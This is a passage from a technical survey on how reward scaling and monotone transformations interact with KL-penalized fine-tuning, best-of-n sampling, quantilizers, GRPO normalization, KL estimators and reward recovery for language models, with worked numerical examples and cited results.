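where u now stands for the response's percentile, the share of the reference model's responses that score lower. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use this formula and prove that no increasing change to the reward affects the percentiles. The formula also describes a tilted policy, with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n thus fixes both the shape of the reward and the temperature.

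Best-of-n sampling also limits how far the policy can move, whatever the rewards. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for n = 2 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Several earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but with few possible responses it is only an upper bound. In the three-response example, the divergence is 0.14.

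Skalse and Abate's theorem is about continuous rules, so it doesn't rule out best-of-n, which is discontinuous at ties. If B's reward rises from just below C's reward of 2 to just above it, the best-of-2 probabilities of A, B and C jump from 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36 to 0.25, 0.51 and 0.24.

Best-of-n selects the same response when a strictly increasing function is applied to the final score. However, if that score is the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, applying such a function to each one before adding them can change which response has the highest total.

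### What ignoring the gaps costs

Among all policies with a given KL divergence from the reference, a tilted policy has the highest average reward, though best-of-n sometimes comes close. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-2 averages 1.11, and the tilted policy with the same divergence averages 1.13. With rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2, the averages are 1.46 and 1.47. Raising the middle reward to 1.9 preserves the ranking, so the best-of-2 policy stays the same, but the tilted policy's probabilities change from 0.28, 0.32 and 0.41 to 0.24, 0.44 and 0.31. A monotone change to the rewards can therefore change the optimal policy under a KL bound, even though it leaves best-of-n unchanged.

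The loss can be much larger when one rare response is far better than the rest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, which have reference probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 returns the middle response 54% of the time and the best one 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.42. The tilted policy with the same divergence returns the best response 62% of the time and averages 0.53. Best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off only at about n = 50, when the rare response is likely to appear among the samples.

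Best-of-n also moves equally far from the reference policy on every prompt, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. Suppose each of two prompts has two equally likely responses, with a reward gap of 0.1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. Best-of-2 gives the better response 75% of the time on both, which raises the average reward by 0.39. A tilted policy with the same average KL divergence gives the better response 51% of the time on the first prompt and 84% on the second, which raises the average reward by 0.52.

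Mroueh bounds the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy whose divergence from the reference is Δ = log n. This bound can't shrink to zero as n grows. For rewards between −M and M, it contains the factor exp(−Δ/2), which shrinks with n, but it also contains exp(2M/β) − 1. Here 2M/β is at least Δ, because tilting can't raise any response's log-probability by more than 2M/β. For n = 2, the bound is already at least 0.6.

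Soft best-of-n, a small change to the method, draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(R/β). As n grows with β fixed, the resulting policy converges to the tilted policy, so the scale of the reward matters again. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence between the two policies is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. This bound is 0.27/n with β = 1 but about 5,500/n with β = 0.1, so closely approximating a strongly tilted policy may take a very large number of samples. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that soft best-of-n also reduces the harm from errors in the reward model, especially when that model is poor.

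All these losses are measured in average reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that this measure is somewhat artificial if people only ever compare responses. They instead use the win rate, which is how often a response beats one drawn from the reference model. Earlier work proved best-of-n suboptimal for average reward by constructing cases where rare responses have very high rewards. Missing such a response lowers the average a lot but barely changes the win rate. Sriraman and Block prove that with a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best win-rate guarantee possible for any method based on sampling and scoring.

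Larger values of n make errors in the reward model more harmful. Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference. If the reward model wrongly ranks a few rare responses at the top, best-of-n will select them when n is large enough.

### Quantilizers and the top fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed another rule based on ranks, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explained the motivation in its announcement *New paper* (2015). An agent that maximizes its stock market winnings does not take into account whether it causes a crash, because its utility function leaves out much of what its operators care about.

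A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability under a base distribution, and samples from that distribution within that fraction. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formal definition, which divides probability among actions tied at the threshold in proportion to their base probabilities. With the reference model as the base distribution and q = 0.5, the policy in the running example gives the three responses probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With q = 0.25, the probabilities are 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Changing B's reward from 1 to 1.9 does not change the policy in either case.

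No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the average of any hidden cost that is never negative can grow by at most the same factor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also raises several problems. Someone has to supply a base distribution they trust and estimate how much error they can accept. Lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Nothing in particular would lead a quantilizer to build other quantilizers when it improves itself or creates new agents.

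Sriraman and Block arrive at the same rule by changing the penalty. They replace the KL divergence with the E_M-divergence, the average over reference responses of how far π/π_ref exceeds a limit M. For rewards between 0 and R_max, they maximize

E[R] − R_max E_M(π, π_ref).

There is no penalty for making a response up to M times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Beyond that, the penalty is R_max per unit of probability, which is at least as much reward as moving that probability could gain. So the best policy makes the highest-reward responses M times as likely until no probability is left, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

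Under this rule, rescaling the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged only if the weight on the penalty grows with them. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with M = 2 and a weight of 2, the best policy gives them probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the rewards triple and the weight stays at 2, moving probability from B to C gains 3 in reward and loses 2 to the penalty, so the best policy always gives C.

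In practice, Sriraman and Block draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M. Because M stays fixed, drawing more samples doesn't increase exploitation of the reward model's errors, as it does with best-of-n. However, every response above the threshold is equally likely to be returned. In the example with a rare, excellent response, setting M = 4 returns that response only 20% of the time and the mediocre one 80%.

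### Other divergences

Most alternatives to the KL penalty leave the reward's scale relevant. Many of them are *f-divergences*, which have the form Σ π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The usual KL divergence corresponds to f(t) = t log t. For a class of smooth functions f, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the optimal policy as

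π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) h((R(x, y) − λ(x))/β),

where h is the inverse of the derivative of f, and λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Adding the same number to all rewards for a prompt raises λ(x) by that number. The two changes cancel, so per-prompt shifts don't change the policy under any such penalty. Multiplying the rewards by c is equivalent to dividing β by c, which generally changes the policy. The formula doesn't cover the E_M-divergence, because its f consists of two straight lines and so has no invertible derivative.

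The *forward* KL divergence, also in the class, swaps the two policies in the usual penalty (the reverse KL) and averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. Its optimal policy is βπ_ref(y|x)/(λ(x) − R(x, y)), so the probability of a bad response falls roughly in inverse proportion to how far its reward is below the best one, instead of exponentially. With β = 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57. Doubling the rewards gives 0.12, 0.13 and 0.75.

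Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, ask when the two directions lead to the same policy. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the forward penalty with reward R matches the reverse penalty with reward

R′(x, y) = −β log(λ(x) − R(x, y)),

up to a per-prompt shift. This function is increasing and convex, so it stretches the gaps near the top. In the example it turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0.55 and 1.90. Switching between the two penalties is therefore equivalent to a monotone transformation of the reward, and its shape varies between prompts because λ(x) does.

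Developers can make this switch by accident. Zhang and Ba show that K3, a common estimate of the KL penalty for each token, averages to the reverse KL but has the gradient of the forward KL. In their experiments, a small model using a search engine answered 42.3% of questions correctly when trained with an improved forward estimate and 36.4% with the matching reverse estimate. Adding a term that kept the model's outputs more varied raised the reverse version to 42.5%, so the advantage of the forward KL may come from preserving variety.

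### A transformation for each way of using the model

The best transformation also depends on how people use the model's responses after training. Suppose a model gives A or C with equal probability. A user who sees one response gets C half the time. A user who draws four and keeps the best gets C 94% of the time, so the occasional excellent response matters most. For an attacker who tries four times and keeps the worst, the occasional terrible response matters most, because the attacker gets A 94% of the time.

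Balashankar and colleagues fix a sampling method, apply it to both the trained model and the reference, and maximize the trained model's win rate minus a KL penalty. They prove that some transformed reward always turns this into the standard KL-penalized problem. If users see a single response, the transformed reward is the response's percentile, with ties counted as half. In the running example, the percentiles are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.9, and the tilted policy with β = 0.5 gives the responses probabilities of 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39 for both sets of rewards.

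For best-of-n and worst-of-n, the optimal function of the percentile u has no simple formula. In calculations with n = 4, however, the exponential e¹⁰ᵘ was nearly optimal for best-of-n because it magnifies differences among the top responses, and −e⁻¹⁰ᵘ was nearly optimal for worst-of-n because it magnifies differences among the bottom ones. The percentile itself was suboptimal in both cases.

They then fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on dialogue and summarization, estimating percentiles from 100 reference responses per prompt. Compared with the best existing method, the exponential transformations raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries, and worst-of-4 win rates by up to 5% for harmlessness. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses and agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

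Converting rewards to percentiles makes a KL-penalized policy insensitive to monotone changes in the original reward, but the developer still has to choose β and the function of the percentile u. The following comparison of the main methods without this conversion assumes that the reference policy stays fixed and that scaling multiplies the rewards for all prompts by the same positive constant.

| Method | Same policy after a per-prompt shift? | Same policy after scaling? | Same policy after any monotone change? |
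|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with fixed β | yes | no | no |
| KL bound | yes | yes | no |
| Best-of-n | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-fraction rule (quantilizer) | yes | yes | yes |

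## Group-normalized training and verifiable rewards

Best-of-n ignores the size of rewards because it uses only their ranking. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the effect of their size by rescaling each prompt's rewards before every update. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and used it to train its reasoning model R1. Developers often combine it with *verifiable rewards*, which come from an automatic check instead of a reward model. For a mathematics problem, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

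At each update, the current model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation),

using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, every score is zero. The update raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers the probability of those with negative scores, subject to a penalty of weight β for moving away from the reference policy.

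In GRPO, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. So do rewards of 5, 6 and 7, or 0, 100 and 200. Shifting a prompt's rewards or scaling them by a positive factor therefore doesn't change the scores, and the shift and factor can differ from prompt to prompt. Raising the middle reward from 1 to 1.9 changes the scores to −1.41, 0.65 and 0.76. With right-or-wrong rewards, any increasing function of the reward amounts to a shift and a positive scaling, so it leaves the scores unchanged.

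### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out which policies GRPO leaves unchanged once training reaches them. Let Ā(y) be the score that answer y gets on average when the rest of the group comes from the current policy. GRPO's usual penalty pulls the answer's probability back towards the reference with a strength of β(1 − π_ref/π). Training settles where this pull balances the score, which gives

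π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − Ā(y)/β).

This differs from the tilted policy. The scores also depend on the policy itself, so the formula is an equation that must be solved for the policy.

In a group of two, the standard deviation is half the gap between the rewards, so the scores are always 1 and −1, and only the sign of the reward difference counts. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the better one has a reference probability of 10%. With β = 1, its probability settles at 32%, whether its reward is higher by 0.001 or by 1,000. If the rewards are noisy and the better answer wins only 55% of comparisons, it settles at 11%. As with reward models trained on comparisons, the result depends on how consistently the better answer wins, not on the size of the reward difference.

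In a very large group, Ā(y) approaches (R(x, y) − E[R])/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. Dividing the reward by σ is equivalent to changing the penalty weight from β to βσ. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens. In the two-answer example, the better answer now settles at 59%, again regardless of the gap between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, that answer stays at 10%. This jump at equality allows GRPO's result to be independent of reward scale, which is impossible for a continuous rule.

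Vojnovic and Yun also found that if GRPO uses the ordinary KL penalty but still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the better of two answers gets all the probability when groups are large and β is small enough. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, β = 1 is small enough, whereas the tilted policy at that β gives the better answer 73% for rewards of 1 and 0. Removing the division too gives the tilted policy again, but with rewards multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, because the group mean includes each answer's own reward. For groups of two, this has the same effect as doubling β.

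### Right-or-wrong rewards

If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, σ = √(p(1 − p)). At a success rate of 50%, σ is 0.5 and GRPO in effect multiplies the reward by 2. At 1%, σ is about 0.1 and the multiplier is about 10. As training raises the success rate on a prompt from 1% to 99%, the multiplier falls from about 10 to 2 and then rises back to about 10. So the trade-off between reward and penalty varies between prompts and during training, even though β stays constant.

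All correct answers to a prompt have the same reward, so the two-answer formula also gives the total probability of a correct answer. With β = 1 and large groups, the results are:

| Success rate of the reference | Multiplier at that rate | Success rate of the tilted policy | Success rate where GRPO settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3% | 51% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 23% | 59% |
| 50% | 2 | 73% | 85% |
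| 90% | 3.3 | 96% | 99% |

If a correct answer earned 0.01 instead of 1, the tilted policy would barely differ from the reference, but the last column would not change. The two methods are harder to tell apart at smaller penalties. With β = 0.04, the default in a popular library in early 2025, both would bring every row above 99%.

Real groups are small, which limits the multiplier. Bay and Yearick (2026) analyse groups of any size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. With eight answers, this is at least 0.33 unless all are correct or all are wrong, so the multiplier never exceeds about 3. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of such groups contain only wrong answers, and their rewards have no effect on the update. A multiplier of 10 would require a group of about 100 with only one correct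 answer.

Without a KL penalty, large-group GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, instead of the average of the success rate p itself. It divides the gradient of p by √(p(1 − p)), which gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% therefore adds about four times as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 51%.

Under GRPO, the developer can no longer make one prompt matter more than another by giving it larger rewards. Suppose a model correctly answers half of the questions on drug doses and half of those on film trivia. The developer gives 100 points for a correct dose and 1 point for a correct trivia answer. Because the same network answers both, some change to it might raise the success rate on doses by 10 percentage points and lower the one on trivia by 20. Maximizing average reward would favor this change. GRPO's normalization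 removes the difference between 100 and 1, so GRPO would discourage it. The developer could include more dose questions in training, but that would scale up the reward and the KL penalty on those questions together, leaving the balance between them unchanged.

### The dispute over dividing by the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation is a mistake. They call its effect a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. It also stops dividing by the length of each answer, because that division weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter while maintaining accuracy. But they removed both divisions together, and the shorter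 answers probably come from removing the division by length.

The effect of the division depends on how difficult the problems are. Bay and Yearick calculate that in Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. Whether this shift is a bias depends on what the developer wants. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

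Direct comparisons on language models give mixed results. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% on school mathematics in two short runs, against 52.6% with standard GRPO. The difference between the methods is about as large as the difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs. *GDPO* (2026) reports a far larger effect on formatting in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Removing the division lowered average accuracy only from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76.3% to zero.

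The group mean introduces another distortion. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight answers gives a usable signal only if at least one is correct, so the mean of any usable group is at least 12.5%. This makes a correct answer look less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this kind of error without removing it.

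When an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group, as with a bonus for differing from the other answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change where training ends even without a penalty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives an example with groups of four, in which the division lowers the predicted equilibrium probability of an answer from 0.875 to 0.686. A trained 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.695.

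### Combining rewards on different scales

If a developer adds several rewards together before normalizing, GRPO can give different totals the same score. For example, when one of two answers fails both the correctness and format checks, the other scores 1 whether it passes both checks or only one, because normalizing a group of two preserves only which answer has the higher total. Normalization can also magnify a small reward. If every answer in a group is correct and the only other reward is a tiny length penalty, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that penalty into scores as large as those for correctness.

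*GDPO* normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. In the group of two, an answer that passes both checks now scores 2, and one that passes a single check scores 1. On the tool-calling task, this raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Normalization removes each reward's scale, so multiplying the format reward by 100 has no effect, and the developer has to set priorities through explicit weights. Rare failures also count heavily. If one answer in eight has a formatting error, it scores −2.6 for format, but if half the answers are wrong, each wrong one scores only −1 for correctness.

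To train a medical assistant, Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Quark Medical Alignment*, 2026) rescale each reward using statistics that stay fixed during training. They adjust the weights as training proceeds, giving more to weak areas and safety risks and less to rewards that duplicate others. GRPO then normalizes the weighted sum within each prompt's group of answers, so only the ratios between the weights, not their overall size, can affect how those answers compare.

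All of these methods require weighing the requirements against each other. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by counting one answer as better than another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1, then A beats C, and B isn't comparable with either. The paper's method, POLPO, applies Luce's formula to DPO's implicit rewards and maximizes the total probability of all rankings that fit the known comparisons.

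In all 15 runs on a small programming task with 60 checks, POLPO reached a 90% chance of passing every check, after about 100,000 sampled programs on average. GRPO with the share of checks passed as its reward (the pass-rate reward) reached that level in 7 of 15 runs, with up to 512,000 sampled programs. GRPO with a reward only for passing every check never reached it. In one version of the task, the pass-rate reward led to programs that passed 98% of checks on average but had a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check.

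### The KL estimator changes the objective

Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. The estimator K1 is log(π/π_ref), and K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π). Both average to the right value over responses from the current policy. But training follows gradients, and these depend on whether the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss and differentiates it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares the four combinations:

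| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | the intended KL penalty; stable | no penalty on average; often unstable |
| K3 | a wrong gradient; training collapsed | a forward KL penalty on each token; stable |

The k1 estimator of KL doesn't work as a loss term because the reference's log-probability doesn't depend on the network being trained, so it disappears from the gradient. The rest of the gradient averages to zero, so raising β adds noise without holding the policy any closer to the reference.

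GRPO adds K3 to the loss, which is why the formula for where it settles contains a pull of β(1 − π_ref/π). The ordinary KL penalty has a pull of β log(π/π_ref). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the two can differ greatly. For a response that has become 100 times as likely as under the reference, the ordinary pull is 4.6β and GRPO's is 0.99β. For a response that has become one-hundredth as likely, they are −4.6β and −99β. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to stop a response from becoming very common, but it can cause very large updates when a response becomes rare.

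*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that, in experiments with β = 0.05, subtracting K1 from the reward worked better than adding K3 to the loss. The relative improvement on mathematics was 6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 16% for Llama-3.1-8B. On science questions outside the training domain, it was 19% and 4%, respectively. We therefore can't identify the objective from a published β unless we also know the estimator and whether the developer put it in the reward or the loss.

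### Equally good answers keep the reference's odds

Even a correctly implemented KL penalty can leave a model with little variety. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) traces this to the optimal policy itself. Under the tilted policy, the odds between two responses are their reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). If two correct answers have the same reward and the reference gives them probabilities of 30% and 2%, weakening the penalty makes wrong answers rarer but leaves the odds between the two correct ones at 15 to 1. A forward KL penalty also preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers.

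Unequal rewards cause the opposite problem when β is small. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. Two responses end up equally likely only if the one with the lower reference probability has a reward that is higher by β times the difference in their reference log-probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a common response has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The rarer response becomes the more likely of the two when β falls below 0.132.

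Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that this balance holds for all good responses. It leaves rewards below a chosen threshold alone. Among the responses above it, it picks the one with the highest reference probability, z, and gives every other good response y the reward

R(x, z) + β log(π_ref(z|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

In the tilted policy, the reference probability of y then cancels, and all good responses become equally likely. With β = 0.1, the correct answer with a reference probability of 2% gets an extra reward of 0.27. This bonus is scaled to β, so if GRPO divided the rewards by their standard deviation, the good responses would generally no longer be equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment used an algorithm without that division.

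In the first experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for each. With ordinary rewards, all runs but one collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced both about equally often. In the chat experiment, a separate reward model gave MARA's outputs average scores of 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA. The standard errors were about 0.1, so only the forward-KL gain is clear. The number of distinct kinds of answer also rose, from about 3.9 to 4.1 with reverse KL and 4.6 with forward KL, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules at the lower of two thresholds, without a consistent gain in structural variety.

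Other researchers change the penalty instead of the reward. Studies commonly find that training with verifiable rewards improves a model's first attempt but often lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) explores other f-divergences as a solution to this problem. *SAGE* reshapes the reference policy where several lines of reasoning seem plausible.

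### Training without a KL penalty

Much reasoning training omits the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a rule-based check, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far training moves the model from the reference model, so the penalty isn't needed. Omitting it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

With β = 0, the exact optimum is again that of a pure maximizer, so scaling all the rewards no longer changes it. For right-or-wrong rewards, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. How such a policy divides its probability among correct answers depends on the starting model and the path of training, since every division earns the same expected reward.

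Suppose each answer has its own parameter, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. Following the gradient of expected reward raises a correct answer's parameter in proportion to its current probability. If two correct answers start at 30% and 2%, the first answer's parameter rises 15 times as fast, and that answer eventually takes all the probability. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards speeds this up without changing the path. With even a tiny KL penalty, the exact optimum would keep the two answers' probabilities at 15 to 1, but training can drift far from that ratio before such a weak penalty has any effect. This may be why the models trained to output 1 or 2 collapsed further than their optimum would suggest.

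*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to expected reward itself, and proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. Training then leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. Doubling all the rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant changes them, which is the opposite of what happens under a KL penalty with fixed β. For example, adding 5 to rewards of 1 and 2 changes the probabilities from 33% and 67% to 46% and 54%.

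A penalty can still help keep training stable when the check is reliable. In *asynchronous* training, the model learns from answers written by earlier versions of itself. *A Comedy of Estimators* found that when these answers were up to ten updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, but a β of only 0.005 kept it stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues also cite ProRL, a project that kept the penalty through long reasoning runs by periodically resetting the reference.

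## What it could mean for a fine-tuned model to share the reward model's objective

Developers often describe a fine-tuned model as having learned its reward model's objective. With a KL penalty, the policy depends on β and the reference as well as on the reward, so this description could mean several things:

- the model ranks responses the way the reward model does;
- it ranks gambles, or whole policies, the same way;
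- it is the exact optimum for that reward, with a given β and reference;
- an observer could recover the reward from its behaviour;
- it goes on pursuing what the reward model rewards in new settings.

### Four test cases

The cases below all use one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C.

| Case | Rewards | Reference | β | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, two values of β | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
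| | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 |
| A reward and its double | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| | 0, 2, 4 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 |
| One reward, two references | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
| | 0, 1, 2 | 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 |
| Opposite rewards, one policy | 0, 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |
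| | 2, 1, 0 | 0.037, 0.163, 0.80 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 |

In the last case, one developer rewards C most and the other rewards A most. The second developer's reference model gives C 80% of the time, so C is still the most likely response after training and has the same probability as in the first developer's model.

*Ranking responses.* If we rank responses by their probability, changing β or doubling the reward makes no difference here, and C comes first, as it does for the reward model. But the model with the 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 reference puts A first, although it was trained on the same reward. If we instead rank responses by how much training raised their probability relative to the reference, every exact optimum ranks them in the same order as its reward. However, the single policy in the last case ranks C first or A first depending on which reference we compare it with, so the finished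 model alone doesn't determine this ranking.

We can't tell from a model's probabilities how it would compare a coin toss between A and C with getting B for certain. We can compare them by treating β log(π/π_ref) as a reward and averaging it. With the right reference, this ranks gambles as the reward model does in all four cases, even if we get β wrong. The penalized objective's ranking of policies is more sensitive to the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a policy that always gives C scores lower than the original model, but with doubled rewards it scores higher, 2.39 against 1.40.

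Sharing the objective could mean that the fine-tuned model is the exact optimum, which is defined only for a given combination of reward, β and reference. The policy 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 is optimal for one reward at β = 0.5 and for twice that reward at β = 1, and the policy in the last case is optimal for two opposite rewards. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so hardly any trained model would qualify, though a model's KL divergence from the tilted policy measures how far it is from the optimum.

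As with DPO's implicit reward, an observer can't recover the reward's scale without knowing β, so the first two cases look the same. Assuming the wrong reference model can reverse the inferred reward ranking. If the observer assumes that the model with probabilities 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 was fine-tuned from a reference with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A seems to have the highest reward and C the lowest.

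*Pursuing the same thing in new settings.* Two networks that give the same probabilities for every prompt will behave identically in any setting presented to them as a prompt. So the two developers in the last case can't both be right that their models will keep pursuing what they rewarded. If the networks match only on the training prompts, they may behave differently on other prompts, and being optimal on the training prompts doesn't determine what they do there. Even an observer who knows the policy exactly may infer a reward that fails when the transitions change.

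### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Take any policy π that gives some probability to the same responses as the reference. Set the reward to β log(π/π_ref). The weights of the tilted policy are then

π_ref(y|x) exp(log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))) = π(y|x),

which already sum to one, so π is the exact optimum. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, so almost any model meets the condition.

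Suppose a bug in the training code leaves a model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three responses. If the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 1, the model is exactly optimal for rewards of 0.18, 0 and −0.69. The untrained reference is optimal for a reward of zero. Saying that a model is optimal for some reward under a KL penalty therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. The DPO theorem uses the same fact, but it doesn't show that a particular model has a goal.

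We can also make any policy π optimal for any reward R by choosing a reference proportional to π exp(−R/β). This is how the opposite rewards in the last test case lead to the same policy.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid this trivial result, in which any policy can be explained by fitting a utility function to it. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs would not be very insightful. Skalse and Abate cite a related theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that degenerate solutions always exist when a learner infers a reward and a model of the agent's behaviour together and prefers whichever pair is simplest overall.

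To test the claim that a fine-tuned model shares the reward model's objective, someone has to fix the reference, β and a limited family of rewards before looking at the policy. If a developer names one reward model, the gap between the log-ratios of any two responses to a prompt should equal their reward gap divided by β, with the same β on every prompt. Best-of-2 sampling fails this test when responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The rewards are evenly spaced, so the log-ratios should be too for any β, but they are −0.69, 0.26 and 0.59, and the step from A to B is about three times the step from B to C. GRPO can also fail because dividing by the standard deviation changes the effective penalty from prompt to prompt.

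If β is unknown, we can still test the relative sizes of the gaps but not their scale. If the reward is unknown but must be a weighted sum of ten features, the same ten weights have to account for the probabilities of thousands of responses, and most policies won't fit any choice of weights. An auditor can estimate the weights on some prompts and check them on others.

### Recovering rewards from fine-tuned models

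Several research groups have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. One method trains a network to tell the fine-tuned model's responses from the reference model's. Suppose y₁ and y₂ answer the same prompt, one from each model, and we don't know which is which. The odds that y₁ came from the fine-tuned model are

π(y₁|x) π_ref(y₂|x) / (π_ref(y₁|x) π(y₂|x)).

For a tilted policy, the reference probabilities and Z(x) cancel, which leaves odds of exp((R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))/β). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a network that learns to give the right odds has learned R/β up to a per-prompt shift. Training the network requires samples from both models but not their probabilities.

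*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with one fine-tuned response and four baseline responses on Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned with five known reward models. The recovered and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs.

They then trained the baseline again, using the recovered reward:

| Model | True reward | KL divergence from the fine-tuned model |
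|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 0.046 |
| Trained to imitate the fine-tuned model | 3.78 | 0.044 |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 0.024 |
| Trained with DPO on the two models' outputs | 4.52 | 0.018 |
| Fine-tuned model | 4.55 | 0 |

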